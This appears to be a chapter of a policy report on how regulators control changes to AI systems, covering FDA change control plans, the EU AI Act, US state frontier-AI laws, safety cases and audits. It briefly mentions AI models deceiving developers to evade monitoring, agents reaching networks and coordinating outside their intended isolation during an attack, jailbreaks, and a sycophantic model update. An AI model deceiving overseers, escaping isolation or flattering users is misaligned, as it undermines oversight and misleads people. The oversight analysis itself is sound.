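- The description of modifications lists each planned change and the performance the changed device must reach. The FDA recommends a limited number of specific, testable changes, such as retraining on new data or supporting another make of scanner. The manufacturer states how often it expects to make changes, whether software will make them automatically, and whether every hospital will get the same version. All changes must stay within the device's intended use.
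- The modification protocol sets out how the manufacturer will collect data, retrain the model, test the result and release the update. It fixes the pass marks in advance and keeps the test data separate from the training data.
- The impact assessment weighs the benefits and risks of each change, alone and combined with the others, and explains how the tests control the risks.

If a change fails its test, the manufacturer must record the failure and abandon the change. It may repeat the test only if an investigation traces the failure to something unrelated to the plan. Without this rule, a manufacturer could keep testing a bad version until it passed by luck. A version with a 5% chance of passing each test would have a 14% chance of passing at least one of three independent tests.

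The protocol compares each new version with both the previous version and the original device. If a manufacturer allowed accuracy to fall by up to two points per update and compared each version only with the one before, accuracy could be ten points lower after five updates. Applying the same limit to the comparison with the original keeps the total loss to two points. Srivastava's rules for retesting don't address this build-up of small changes.

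The FDA also requires a new device identifier for a new version, if the device is of a kind that must carry one.

The guidance is not binding, but a manufacturer that departs from an authorised plan generally puts its device in breach of US law. The FDA can respond with measures such as seizure or an injunction.

### A patient monitor: one permitted change and one that needs approval

One of the FDA's hypothetical examples of these plans covers intensive care software that reads signals such as blood pressure and sounds an alarm when a patient becomes unstable. Under the plan, the manufacturer may retrain the model to reduce false alarms, provided that its sensitivity (the share of real episodes it detects) stays within a fixed margin of the original model's.

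The FDA leaves the numbers blank. Suppose the original sensitivity is 90% and the margin is three points. The retrained model detects 890 of 1,000 episodes in the test data, or 89%. The manufacturer must show that the true sensitivity is above 87% even after allowing for chance:

p̂ − 1.96 × √(p̂(1 − p̂)/n) > p₀ − δ,

where p̂ is the observed sensitivity, n the number of episodes, p₀ the original sensitivity and δ the margin. The left side is 87.1%, so the model narrowly passes. If it had detected 445 of 500 episodes, the observed rate would still be 89%, but the left side would be 86.3% and the model would fail. For simplicity, this treats the original 90% as exact.

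Statisticians call this a non-inferiority test, and it places the burden of proof on the manufacturer. A small sample therefore makes the test harder to pass, whereas it makes a real change easier to miss when an outsider tests an API for changes.

If the false-alarm rate has also fallen significantly, the manufacturer updates the label, tells users, records the change and releases the new version without having to apply to the FDA.

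In another version of the example, the manufacturer retrains the model, notices that it can now predict instability before it begins, and wants to add this to the device's stated uses. The plan contains no method for testing predictions, so the manufacturer needs a new approval. A hash of the weights would not help enforce this requirement, because the manufacturer could start claiming the new use without changing the model again.

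A change on the list can also need new approval if it isn't tested as planned. The FDA's example is software that recommends ventilator settings, which the manufacturer plans to retrain for a particular group of patients. The manufacturer retrains it, but has to use a different reference standard (the method of deciding the right answer) from the one in the protocol. The FDA requires a new submission because it approved the change only together with the planned test.

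### How many devices have plans, and how well they work

Few manufacturers use the plans. *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices* (Eglovitch, 2026) reports that Patryk Dabek and colleagues at Washington University School of Medicine found plans for 43 of the 794 AI-enabled devices authorised from 2023 to 2025, or 5.4%. They looked in each plan for a list of changes, a protocol, an impact assessment and an explanation of how the manufacturer would notify users, and found all four in 72% of the plans. They worked from FDA databases, so some plans may include elements that the public record omits.

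Of the plans that explained how users would learn about a change, 70% relied on the label or instructions and 30% on direct messages. A label is a weak way to announce that an alarm now behaves differently, because a nurse who already knows the device may not reread its instructions.

Dabek and colleagues call the low uptake a possible "missed opportunity for improving device performance". But they studied only the plans, so their figures do not show how many manufacturers have used them, how many changes failed a test, or whether the updated devices worked better for patients. Some manufacturers may also have little reason to write a PCCP because they do not intend to retrain their models.

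The manufacturer holds most of the evidence needed to answer these questions. It keeps the test results in its own quality records, and the FDA does not intend to review again whether changes made under a plan are adequate. If the manufacturer later applies for another change, it should summarise the earlier ones. The FDA could learn a lot by collecting the test results from different manufacturers.

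The UK's medicines and devices regulator, the MHRA, also supports the use of predetermined change control plans (PCCPs) but has not yet written them into its device law, according to its *AI Airlock Post Market Surveillance and PCCPs Simulation Report*.

### The EU's rules for high-risk systems

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, applies a similar idea beyond medicine. It classes AI systems as high-risk if they serve listed purposes, such as screening job applicants or assessing creditworthiness, or if they are safety components of certain regulated products. Before selling such a system, the provider must complete a conformity assessment, which checks whether the system meets the Act's requirements, including those on accuracy, data quality and human oversight.

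These duties do not apply yet. They were due to start in August 2026 for the listed purposes and August 2027 for regulated products. The Digital Omnibus, an amending law that entered into force on 27 July 2026, postponed those dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 respectively (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). It also amended parts of the Act, so the 2024 wording of the articles discussed here may no longer match the consolidated text.

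In the 2024 text, Article 3(23) defines a substantial modification as a change after release that the provider did not foresee or plan in the initial conformity assessment, and that either affects the system's compliance with the requirements or alters its intended purpose. Article 43(4) requires a new assessment after any substantial modification. For systems that continue to learn in use, it exempts changes that the provider determined in advance and described in the technical documentation.

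Suppose a company sells software that ranks job applicants. Its documentation provides for monthly retraining on new applications and sets limits on the error rate for men and for women. Retraining within those limits does not require a new assessment. The company does need a new assessment if it replaces the underlying language model without having planned to and accuracy falls below the required level. It also needs one if it starts selling the software for an unplanned use, choosing which employees to dismiss.

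The exemption covers only systems that continue to learn. If engineers retrain this system by hand each month, it arguably does not qualify. That may make little practical difference, because the definition of a substantial modification already excludes planned changes.

The greater difference is that the FDA reviews a PCCP before the manufacturer can use it, whereas under the AI Act, providers carry out the conformity assessment themselves for most of the listed purposes, including hiring. They can therefore write the list of permitted changes, set the limits and approve both. National authorities can demand the documents later, but nobody outside the company has to read them beforehand.

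### What the EU requires companies to keep

Several articles govern the records that an investigator would need. In the 2024 text they require the following:

| Article | Who must act | Duty |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | Provider | Build the system so that it can automatically log events relevant to risks, substantial modifications and monitoring |
| 19 | Provider | Keep the logs under its control for at least six months |
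| 26 | Deployer (the organisation using the system) | Monitor the system in use, and keep the logs under its control for at least six months |
| 18 | Provider | Keep the technical documentation and declaration of conformity for ten years after the system goes on the market or into service |
| 72 | Provider | Follow a plan to collect and analyse data on the system's performance throughout its life |

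The gap between keeping logs for six months and technical documentation for ten years could be a serious problem. Suppose the software rejects an applicant at 14:00 on 20 June 2028, and she complains in January 2029. Unless another law or the system's purpose called for a longer period, both companies could have deleted the log in December. The technical documentation would still show which changes the provider had planned and tested, but perhaps not which version ranked this applicant.

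Even a surviving log might not identify the system's version. Article 12 sets minimum log contents only for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a database. These include the time of use, the database and the people who verified the match, but not the version. A provider could sensibly argue that every log must include the version because it is relevant to detecting substantial modifications, but the article does not explicitly require this.

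Article 72 addresses a different weakness of advance approval: a system can get worse without anyone changing it. For example, the ranking software may become less accurate if job applicants start using chatbots to write their applications. The provider has to collect data that would let it detect such a decline. This monitoring is only as good as the information from deployers, who may never learn how well a rejected applicant would have done the job.

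### Why the approach fits general-purpose models poorly

The patient monitor has a stated purpose and two error rates that its manufacturer can measure. A general-purpose language model has too many uses to list in full, including writing code, discussing symptoms and planning a holiday.

The FDA raised this problem for medical products in *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, an August 2026 discussion paper that sets no rules. Such products accept open-ended requests, and changes to their models, prompts, retrieval or guardrails can make them hard to confine to an intended use, according to Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Input For Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026). The FDA also considers it impractical to test every input a product might encounter, according to Mondaq's *A US Discussion Paper On How To Regulate Generative AI-enabled Medical Devices*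 (2026).

Testing only the most important properties would still be demanding. Suppose a plan protects 50 properties of a chatbot, each with its own non-inferiority test, and a harmless update has a 90% chance of passing each test. If the tests are independent, the update has only about a 0.5% chance of passing them all. For a 90% chance of passing them all, it would need a 99.8% chance of passing each one, which would require much larger samples or wider margins. Wider margins would let through more harmful updates.

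Many medical products also use another company's model, which the supplier may update after the product's release, as the National Law Review's *Generative AI Is Coming to Medical Devices* points out. A manufacturer can't plan changes it doesn't control. It can build on a fixed version of the model, but only until the supplier retires that version.

The FDA Law Blog's *Regulating a Moving Target* makes the more basic objection that the discussion paper does not explain how manufacturers should write the requirements that would determine the pass marks. A doctor using the patient monitor can usually establish whether a patient became unstable, but doctors may disagree about what a good answer would have been in a long conversation about a patient's symptoms. Such conversations therefore have no obvious measure of performance to maintain.

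A plan written before the April 2025 update to GPT-4o would probably have set no limit on sycophancy, since OpenAI was not testing for it, and the update might have met every pass mark. But an FDA-style protocol has to describe how the manufacturer will retrain its model, so the update's new reward signal would have required a new review unless the plan had listed it. The reviewers would still have had to think of testing for sycophancy.

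### Possible answers to these objections

A defender of advance approval could reply that regulators should approve products instead of models. A hospital's triage assistant has a specific purpose even if the model behind it does not. The assistant's manufacturer can restrict what it discusses, keep the model version fixed and measure how often it misses an emergency. The AI Act's high-risk rules already work largely this way, since they depend on what a system is for, while separate duties cover general-purpose models.

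The FDA has raised the similar possibility that a model's developer could submit a file about the model to the agency. This would not authorise the model for any medical use, and each device manufacturer would still have to demonstrate safety and effectiveness itself, according to Applied Clinical Trials (2026). This is a good approach for specialised products, but it doesn't cover someone who asks an ordinary chatbot about chest pain.

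For general-purpose services, a plan could list properties that must not get worse instead of permitted uses. For example, a provider might be allowed to edit its system prompt as long as the refusal rate for weapons requests fell by no more than half a percentage point. Such a limit would have caught some of the drops in refusals in compressed models, and it doesn't require anyone to predict what users will ask for. But it protects only the listed properties, and for very rare harms, no test of practical size can show that the rate has stayed the same.

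The FDA's discussion paper also suggests evaluating generative products somewhat as medical schools evaluate doctors. A product would first take standardised tests of knowledge, safety and communication. The manufacturer would then confirm its performance in realistic conditions, for example by running it in a hospital without letting its answers affect care. Examiners judge doctors on a sample of their work because they cannot test every case, and the same reasoning applies to a chatbot. But a supplier can replace a chatbot's model in an afternoon, and doctors do not usually change that quickly. Somebody would have to decide which replacements require a new examination, the question a PCCP was meant to settle.

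The FDA is also considering whether to accept more uncertainty before approval in return for closer monitoring afterwards. Its suggestions include periodic benchmarks and clinician review of sampled answers, according to the FDA Law Blog. Scheduled monitoring can reveal unintended drift that testing only after planned changes could miss. It suits common errors that clinicians can recognise and correct, but it is a poor substitute for prior testing where a single failure could kill many people.

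## What frontier developers must re-test, record and open to outsiders

Regulators can ask whether a change to a medical device stays within its stated purpose, but the most capable general-purpose models have no such purpose. For these models, lawmakers in the EU, California, New York and Illinois require developers to assess the gravest risks, report on each new model and notify the authorities of serious incidents. The EU's rules and California's SB 53 already apply. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act and Illinois's SB 315 take effect on 1 January 2027.

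| | EU Code of Practice | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act, as amended | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What triggers a new report | A new model, or a change that materially undermines the last report | A new or "substantially modified" model | Same as California | Same as California |
| What the developer records | Risk assessments, tests, results and safeguards | Summaries of risk assessments and their results | Same as California | Same, in machine-readable form, plus an audit report |
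| How long it keeps the record | Ten years from release | Five years, for redacted passages only | Same as California | Same, but the audit report for as long as the model is deployed plus five years |
| Who may check | The European Commission and outside evaluators | No outside check required | No outside check required | An independent auditor every year from 2028 |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | From two days, depending on the harm | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |

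### The EU's Code of Practice

The EU's AI Act puts extra duties on providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk". It presumes that a model poses this risk if it was trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. The threshold in the state laws is ten times as high, at 10²⁶. The drafters of the Code's safety chapter assumed that only about five to 15 providers would have these EU duties, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents*.

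The Code is a voluntary way to comply with the Act. Providers may show compliance by other means, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). CSET, a think tank at Georgetown University, calls the safety chapter the clearest account so far of how the EU expects developers to test and secure their models.

Providers that sign the European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) agree to evaluate a model throughout its life and to keep assessing whether their safeguards work. Before release, they send the Commission's AI Office a Model Report on the risks they found and how they dealt with them, according to BCLP's *The EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice*. The report must justify the remaining risks and list foreseeable conditions under which that justification would no longer hold.

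The provider must update the report if it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined the justification. Examples include further training, access to new tools, a different pattern of use and a serious incident. If the provider makes such a change on purpose, it must finish the new assessment before releasing the change. It also sends updates on its most capable models at least every six months, with exceptions such as when a model's abilities and behaviour have not changed.

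After release, the provider monitors the model for signs that the risks have become unacceptable. As part of this, it gives independent evaluators free access to the model, including a version with few safeguards. It keeps its documentation for ten years after release. The documentation covers the model and its tests but does not include a log of individual answers, so it would not by itself show which configuration answered a particular request.

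Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has had the power to demand information, obtain access to models and order recalls. Enforcement starts in 2027 for models that were already on the market when the rules began in August 2025, according to SCL's *EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available*. The Commission can use its access to test the current model, but it needs the provider's records to find out what was running last June.

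### California's reports on modified models

SB 53 covers developers of models above the 10²⁶ threshold. Its text, listed as *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) in AGORA's database of AI laws, requires a transparency report before or at the release of a new model or a "substantially modified version" of an existing one. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also summarise their catastrophic risk assessments and the results. Catastrophic risk is roughly the risk that a single incident kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does over $1 billion of damage.

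The legislature did not define "substantially modified". Large developers must explain in their published frameworks how they decide whether a change qualifies. The statute counts fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and "other material modifications" towards a model's training compute, which suggests lawmakers were thinking mainly of changes to the weights. But it also defines an AI model as an "engineered or machine-based system", which might include the prompt. A developer can reasonably read the term as covering only changes to the weights.

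A developer must comply with its own framework, so a precise criterion in it becomes legally binding. If every change to a safeguard classifier counts as substantial under the framework, the developer has to publish a new report for each one. This gives developers a reason to keep their criteria vague.

The report must include the release date, supported languages, intended uses and restrictions, but it need not include a hash, a dated snapshot or the system prompt used in the tests. A developer could therefore comply fully and still leave readers unable to tell which configuration it had tested.

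California's record-keeping rule is also narrow. A developer that redacts a published document must keep the redacted information for five years, but the statute contains no general duty to keep the test prompts, the model's answers or the grading rules.

### What New York removed from the RAISE Act

The original RAISE Act, as given in AGORA's *New York A6453 (RAISE Act)* (2025), required a large developer to record its tests and results in enough detail "for third parties to replicate the testing procedure". The developer had to keep this record for as long as the model was deployed plus five years.

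The New York State Senate's *Senate Bill S8828* (2026) removed that duty. It repealed the whole article and replaced it with a text close to California's, which calls for summaries; the only material it requires developers to keep is what they redact. New York adopted the amendment on 27 March 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*. The amendment also moved the Act's start date to 1 January 2027.

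With the full test procedure, an outsider could check whether a property still held by putting the same requests to the running service and comparing the results. A summary such as "refused 98% of harmful requests" doesn't include enough detail for this.

The amendment also narrowed the incidents that developers must report. The 2025 text covered a "critical failure of any technical or administrative controls" if the failure showed an increased risk of critical harm. The new definition of a critical safety incident mostly requires injury, death or a catastrophe. The main exception is when a model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk, outside a test designed to elicit the deception. A safeguard that failed for a week without hurting anyone would probably go unreported.

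New York still gives developers less time than California to report an incident, 72 hours instead of 15 days. California's period starts when the developer discovers the incident, while New York's can start earlier, once the developer knows enough to reasonably believe one occurred. Neither deadline would have shortened the period of up to 55 days in which OpenAI's records of the Medicare access went unrecognised, and that access probably fell outside the definition of an incident anyway.

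A new office in New York's Department of Financial Services could restore some of what the legislature removed, because it can adopt rules and consider further reporting requirements. *The RAISE Act Still Lacks A Meaningful Third-Party Assessment Regime*, a post on the forum LessWrong, objects that the department lacks the necessary expertise and that the Act leaves outside assessment almost entirely to developers.

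### Annual audits in Illinois

Illinois is the first state to require independent audits of frontier developers, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). OpenAI and Anthropic supported the bill, the Daily Herald reports. Apart from the audits, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* closely follows California's law, and it too leaves the definition of "substantially modified" to the developer's framework. The framework and audit requirements both begin on 1 January 2028.

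From then on, each large developer must hire an auditor every year. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee may not depend on the result. The auditor gets access to "all materials reasonably necessary", including unredacted documents, but the developer can require the auditor to work on the developer's premises and can restrict copying and note-taking. Within 30 days of receiving the auditor's report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy.

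Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) fairly describes this as a move from self-reporting to independent verification, but the auditor verifies the developer's compliance, not the model's behaviour. The auditor must assess whether the developer followed its framework, published the required reports and has adequate internal controls. The Act does not require the auditor to repeat any safety test, and its access clause mentions materials but not the running model. An auditor might need to run tests to judge some frameworks, and might argue that the clause allows it.

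The penalties are small for companies of this size. The maximum is $1 million for a first violation, or 0.2% of the lowest revenue at which the audit duty applies, and $3 million for each later violation. A shortage of auditors may be a bigger problem at first. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* estimates that the later start date gives the field about a year and a half to build the expertise.

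### A changed system prompt under each set of rules

In the earlier example of a release record, a provider added a request for shorter answers to its system prompt on 10 June and did not change the weights. Refusals fell from 980 to 968 out of 1,000 harmful requests, and the provider restored the old prompt on 12 June. Suppose this happens in 2028, when all four sets of rules apply, and the requests concern weapons capable of mass casualties.

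- **EU.** If the Model Report listed a refusal rate below 97% as a condition that would undo its justification, the provider had to reassess and update the report before releasing the prompt. If the report listed no such condition, the provider had to judge for itself whether the change was material. It could argue that a request for brevity was not.
- **California.** The provider had to publish a new report only if it regarded the edited service as a substantially modified model. Under a framework that counts only changes to weights, it owed nothing. There was no reportable incident, because nobody was hurt and the model deceived no one.
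- **New York.** The answer is the same as in California. Even the original Act would not have required a new test for this edit, but an outsider with the recorded procedure could have run one.
- **Illinois.** The provider again owed no report in June. The next auditor could ask whether it had followed its own criterion. If the criterion ignored prompts, the auditor would record compliance.

So nobody is clearly required to re-test or report, except under an EU report with a well-chosen condition. Under all four sets of rules, whether the change was large enough to require an assessment depends on its effect, which the provider knows only because it chose to rerun the refusal test. A provider that skipped the test could honestly say it had no reason to think the change was material.

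A rule could avoid this by requiring a short test after any change to a listed layer, whatever result the provider expects. The result would determine whether a full assessment was necessary. The EU's high-risk rules avoid part of the problem because they depend partly on whether the provider planned the change in advance, but they also depend on the change's effect.

If the edit had instead removed an instruction to refuse weapons requests, and the published report had described that instruction as a safeguard, the EU Code would give strong grounds for an update. The three state laws prohibit materially false or misleading statements about the management of catastrophic risk, so a provider that kept repeating that description could break the law without having "substantially modified" anything.

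### Safety cases with stated failure conditions

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough in a stated setting. Its main advantage over a list of test results is that readers can see which results support each conclusion. If a result stops applying, they can see which conclusions lose support.

Developers in other industries usually write a safety case before deployment and revise it by hand, if at all. In *Dynamic safety cases for frontier AI* (2024), Cârlan and colleagues proposed linking each claim in a safety case to measurements that software can check after release, an idea they adapted from self-driving cars. Each measurement has a threshold, and crossing it warns the developer that the linked claim may no longer hold.

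The system-prompt example shows how this could work. Suppose a provider's safety case rests on this claim: "Of the harmful requests in our test, at most 0.15% get a usable answer." As in the earlier calculation for tests with the safeguards off, that share is u × m. In June the model failed to refuse 2.0% of the requests (u), and the classifier missed 5% of the resulting harmful answers in a separate test (m). The product is 0.10%, and the claim holds. With m fixed at 5%, u can rise to 3% before the product reaches 0.15%. The provider can therefore write the conditions that would invalidate the claim into the safety case:

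| Part of the argument | Evidence | What would invalidate it |
|---|---|---|
| The model refuses most harmful requests | 980 of 1,000 refused, release 41 | A release with no test result, or fewer than 970 refusals |
| The classifier catches most of the rest | 5% missed | A higher miss rate, or any period with the classifier off |
| The test requests resemble real attacks | Review by outside experts | A new jailbreak that works on the live service |

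The new prompt fails the first condition as soon as it goes live, because release 42 has no test result. The result is later recorded as 968, so u is 3.2% and the product is 0.16%. The overall claim now fails even though the classifier has not changed. The provider has to restore the old prompt, improve the classifier or defend a weaker claim. It can't decide afterwards that 968 was close enough, because it wrote down the threshold beforehand.

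With 980 refusals out of 1,000, the 95% margin of error is about 0.9 points, so the result only just supports the 97% threshold. The classifier's miss rate, m, is also uncertain, and a prompt that produces shorter answers might make harmful ones harder to recognise. A careful safety case would therefore require a new measurement of m after the same edit.

A more basic weakness is that the provider chooses the claims, indicators and thresholds. Like a change control plan, a safety case covers only the properties somebody thought to include. The method can show when an argument has lost its support, but not that the argument was good to begin with. It is still better than an undefined phrase like "substantially modified", because an outsider can check whether a stated condition has occurred.

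In September 2026 OpenAI proposed that developers should need a safety case before continuing a frontier training run. This safety case would address dangers that arise before release, which were hard to dismiss after the July attack on Hugging Face. Its failure conditions might include an agent reaching a network it should not be able to reach. But a safety case for a training run provides little evidence about the service that customers later use, which has its own prompts, tools and filters. The provider would need a second safety case for deployment, or at least another branch of the first.

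### Embedded evaluators

In the same month, Anthropic and OpenAI pledged to accept embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside a company and have continuing access to its systems. The closest precedent in the incidents described earlier is the METR and Redwood team's six days at OpenAI, but that team arrived after the attack and depended on OpenAI for transcripts. An evaluator already there in June might have seen the first alert and asked why agents that were supposed to be isolated had a message board.

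A general pledge to give outside evaluators access leaves important terms open. To check whether a system's safety properties held at a given time in deployment, an evaluator would need more than finished reports. They would need to see the release record and the logs, run tests on the live service and be able to report problems to someone outside the company. The company also should not be able to remove an evaluator for an unwelcome finding.

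State law could make such a pledge binding. California, New York and Illinois require large developers to describe in their frameworks how they use third parties, and to comply with those descriptions. If Anthropic wrote its pledge on embedded evaluators into its framework, failing to provide the promised access could become a violation. Anthropic could later amend the framework, but it would have to publish the change and a justification within 30 days. These requirements don't cover a pledge made only in a blog post.

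No developer had to undergo a state-mandated audit in 2026, because Illinois's requirement does not begin until 2028. Until then, outside scrutiny in the US depends largely on what developers agree to.

### Periodic audits or continuous access

One view is that periodic audits are enough if developers declare their changes. Financial auditors check samples of transactions against independent records rather than watching every one, and the prospect of a check discourages cheating. Annual audits also cost less than permanent access, expose fewer secrets and leave the auditor less dependent on the daily goodwill of the company's staff.

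The sampling argument holds up fairly well even for brief changes. The edited prompt ran for about two days, or 2/365 of the year. If traffic is steady and the auditor picks n saved answers at random, the chance of missing those two days entirely is

(363/365)ⁿ.

The auditor needs about 550 answers for a 95% chance of finding at least one from that period. This modest sample is enough only if the provider has kept a complete log and each answer carries a reliable release number. The attested audits described earlier could give stronger evidence of which model was running, though not necessarily of which prompt was in use.

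On the other view, only continuous access is enough. A developer can change a prompt in minutes, and an audit may not reveal the change for a year. If the auditor in the example starts work in January 2029, the bad prompt will have been gone for almost seven months. The finding may still help prevent a repeat, but it comes too late for anyone harmed in June. Supporters of continuous access can also point out that auditors mostly see what developers have decided to record, and that the Hugging Face attack went on for days while the evidence was in OpenAI's own systems.

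But continuous access does not guarantee that anyone will notice a problem. OpenAI's staff had continuous access in June and let the flagged run continue. An embedded evaluator would have just as much material to review, and METR needed a model to read 1,300 transcripts. An evaluator who works beside a company's staff for a year may also come to share their assumptions. Illinois's rules on financial interests and fees would be a sensible minimum for embedded evaluators too, but they do not cover friendship or the hope of a job at the company.

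The case for periodic audits depends on developers declaring their changes, and this is its weakest point. None of the three state laws requires a developer to declare an ordinary prompt edit, and the EU Code does so only if the edit is material. With a complete list of changes and a short test after each one, annual audits would probably be adequate for problems where a delay of some months is tolerable, such as a small rise in bad medical advice that users can report. They would not be adequate for help with weapons capable of mass casualties, where someone outside the company needs to be able to see the change and its test result before the new version reaches users.
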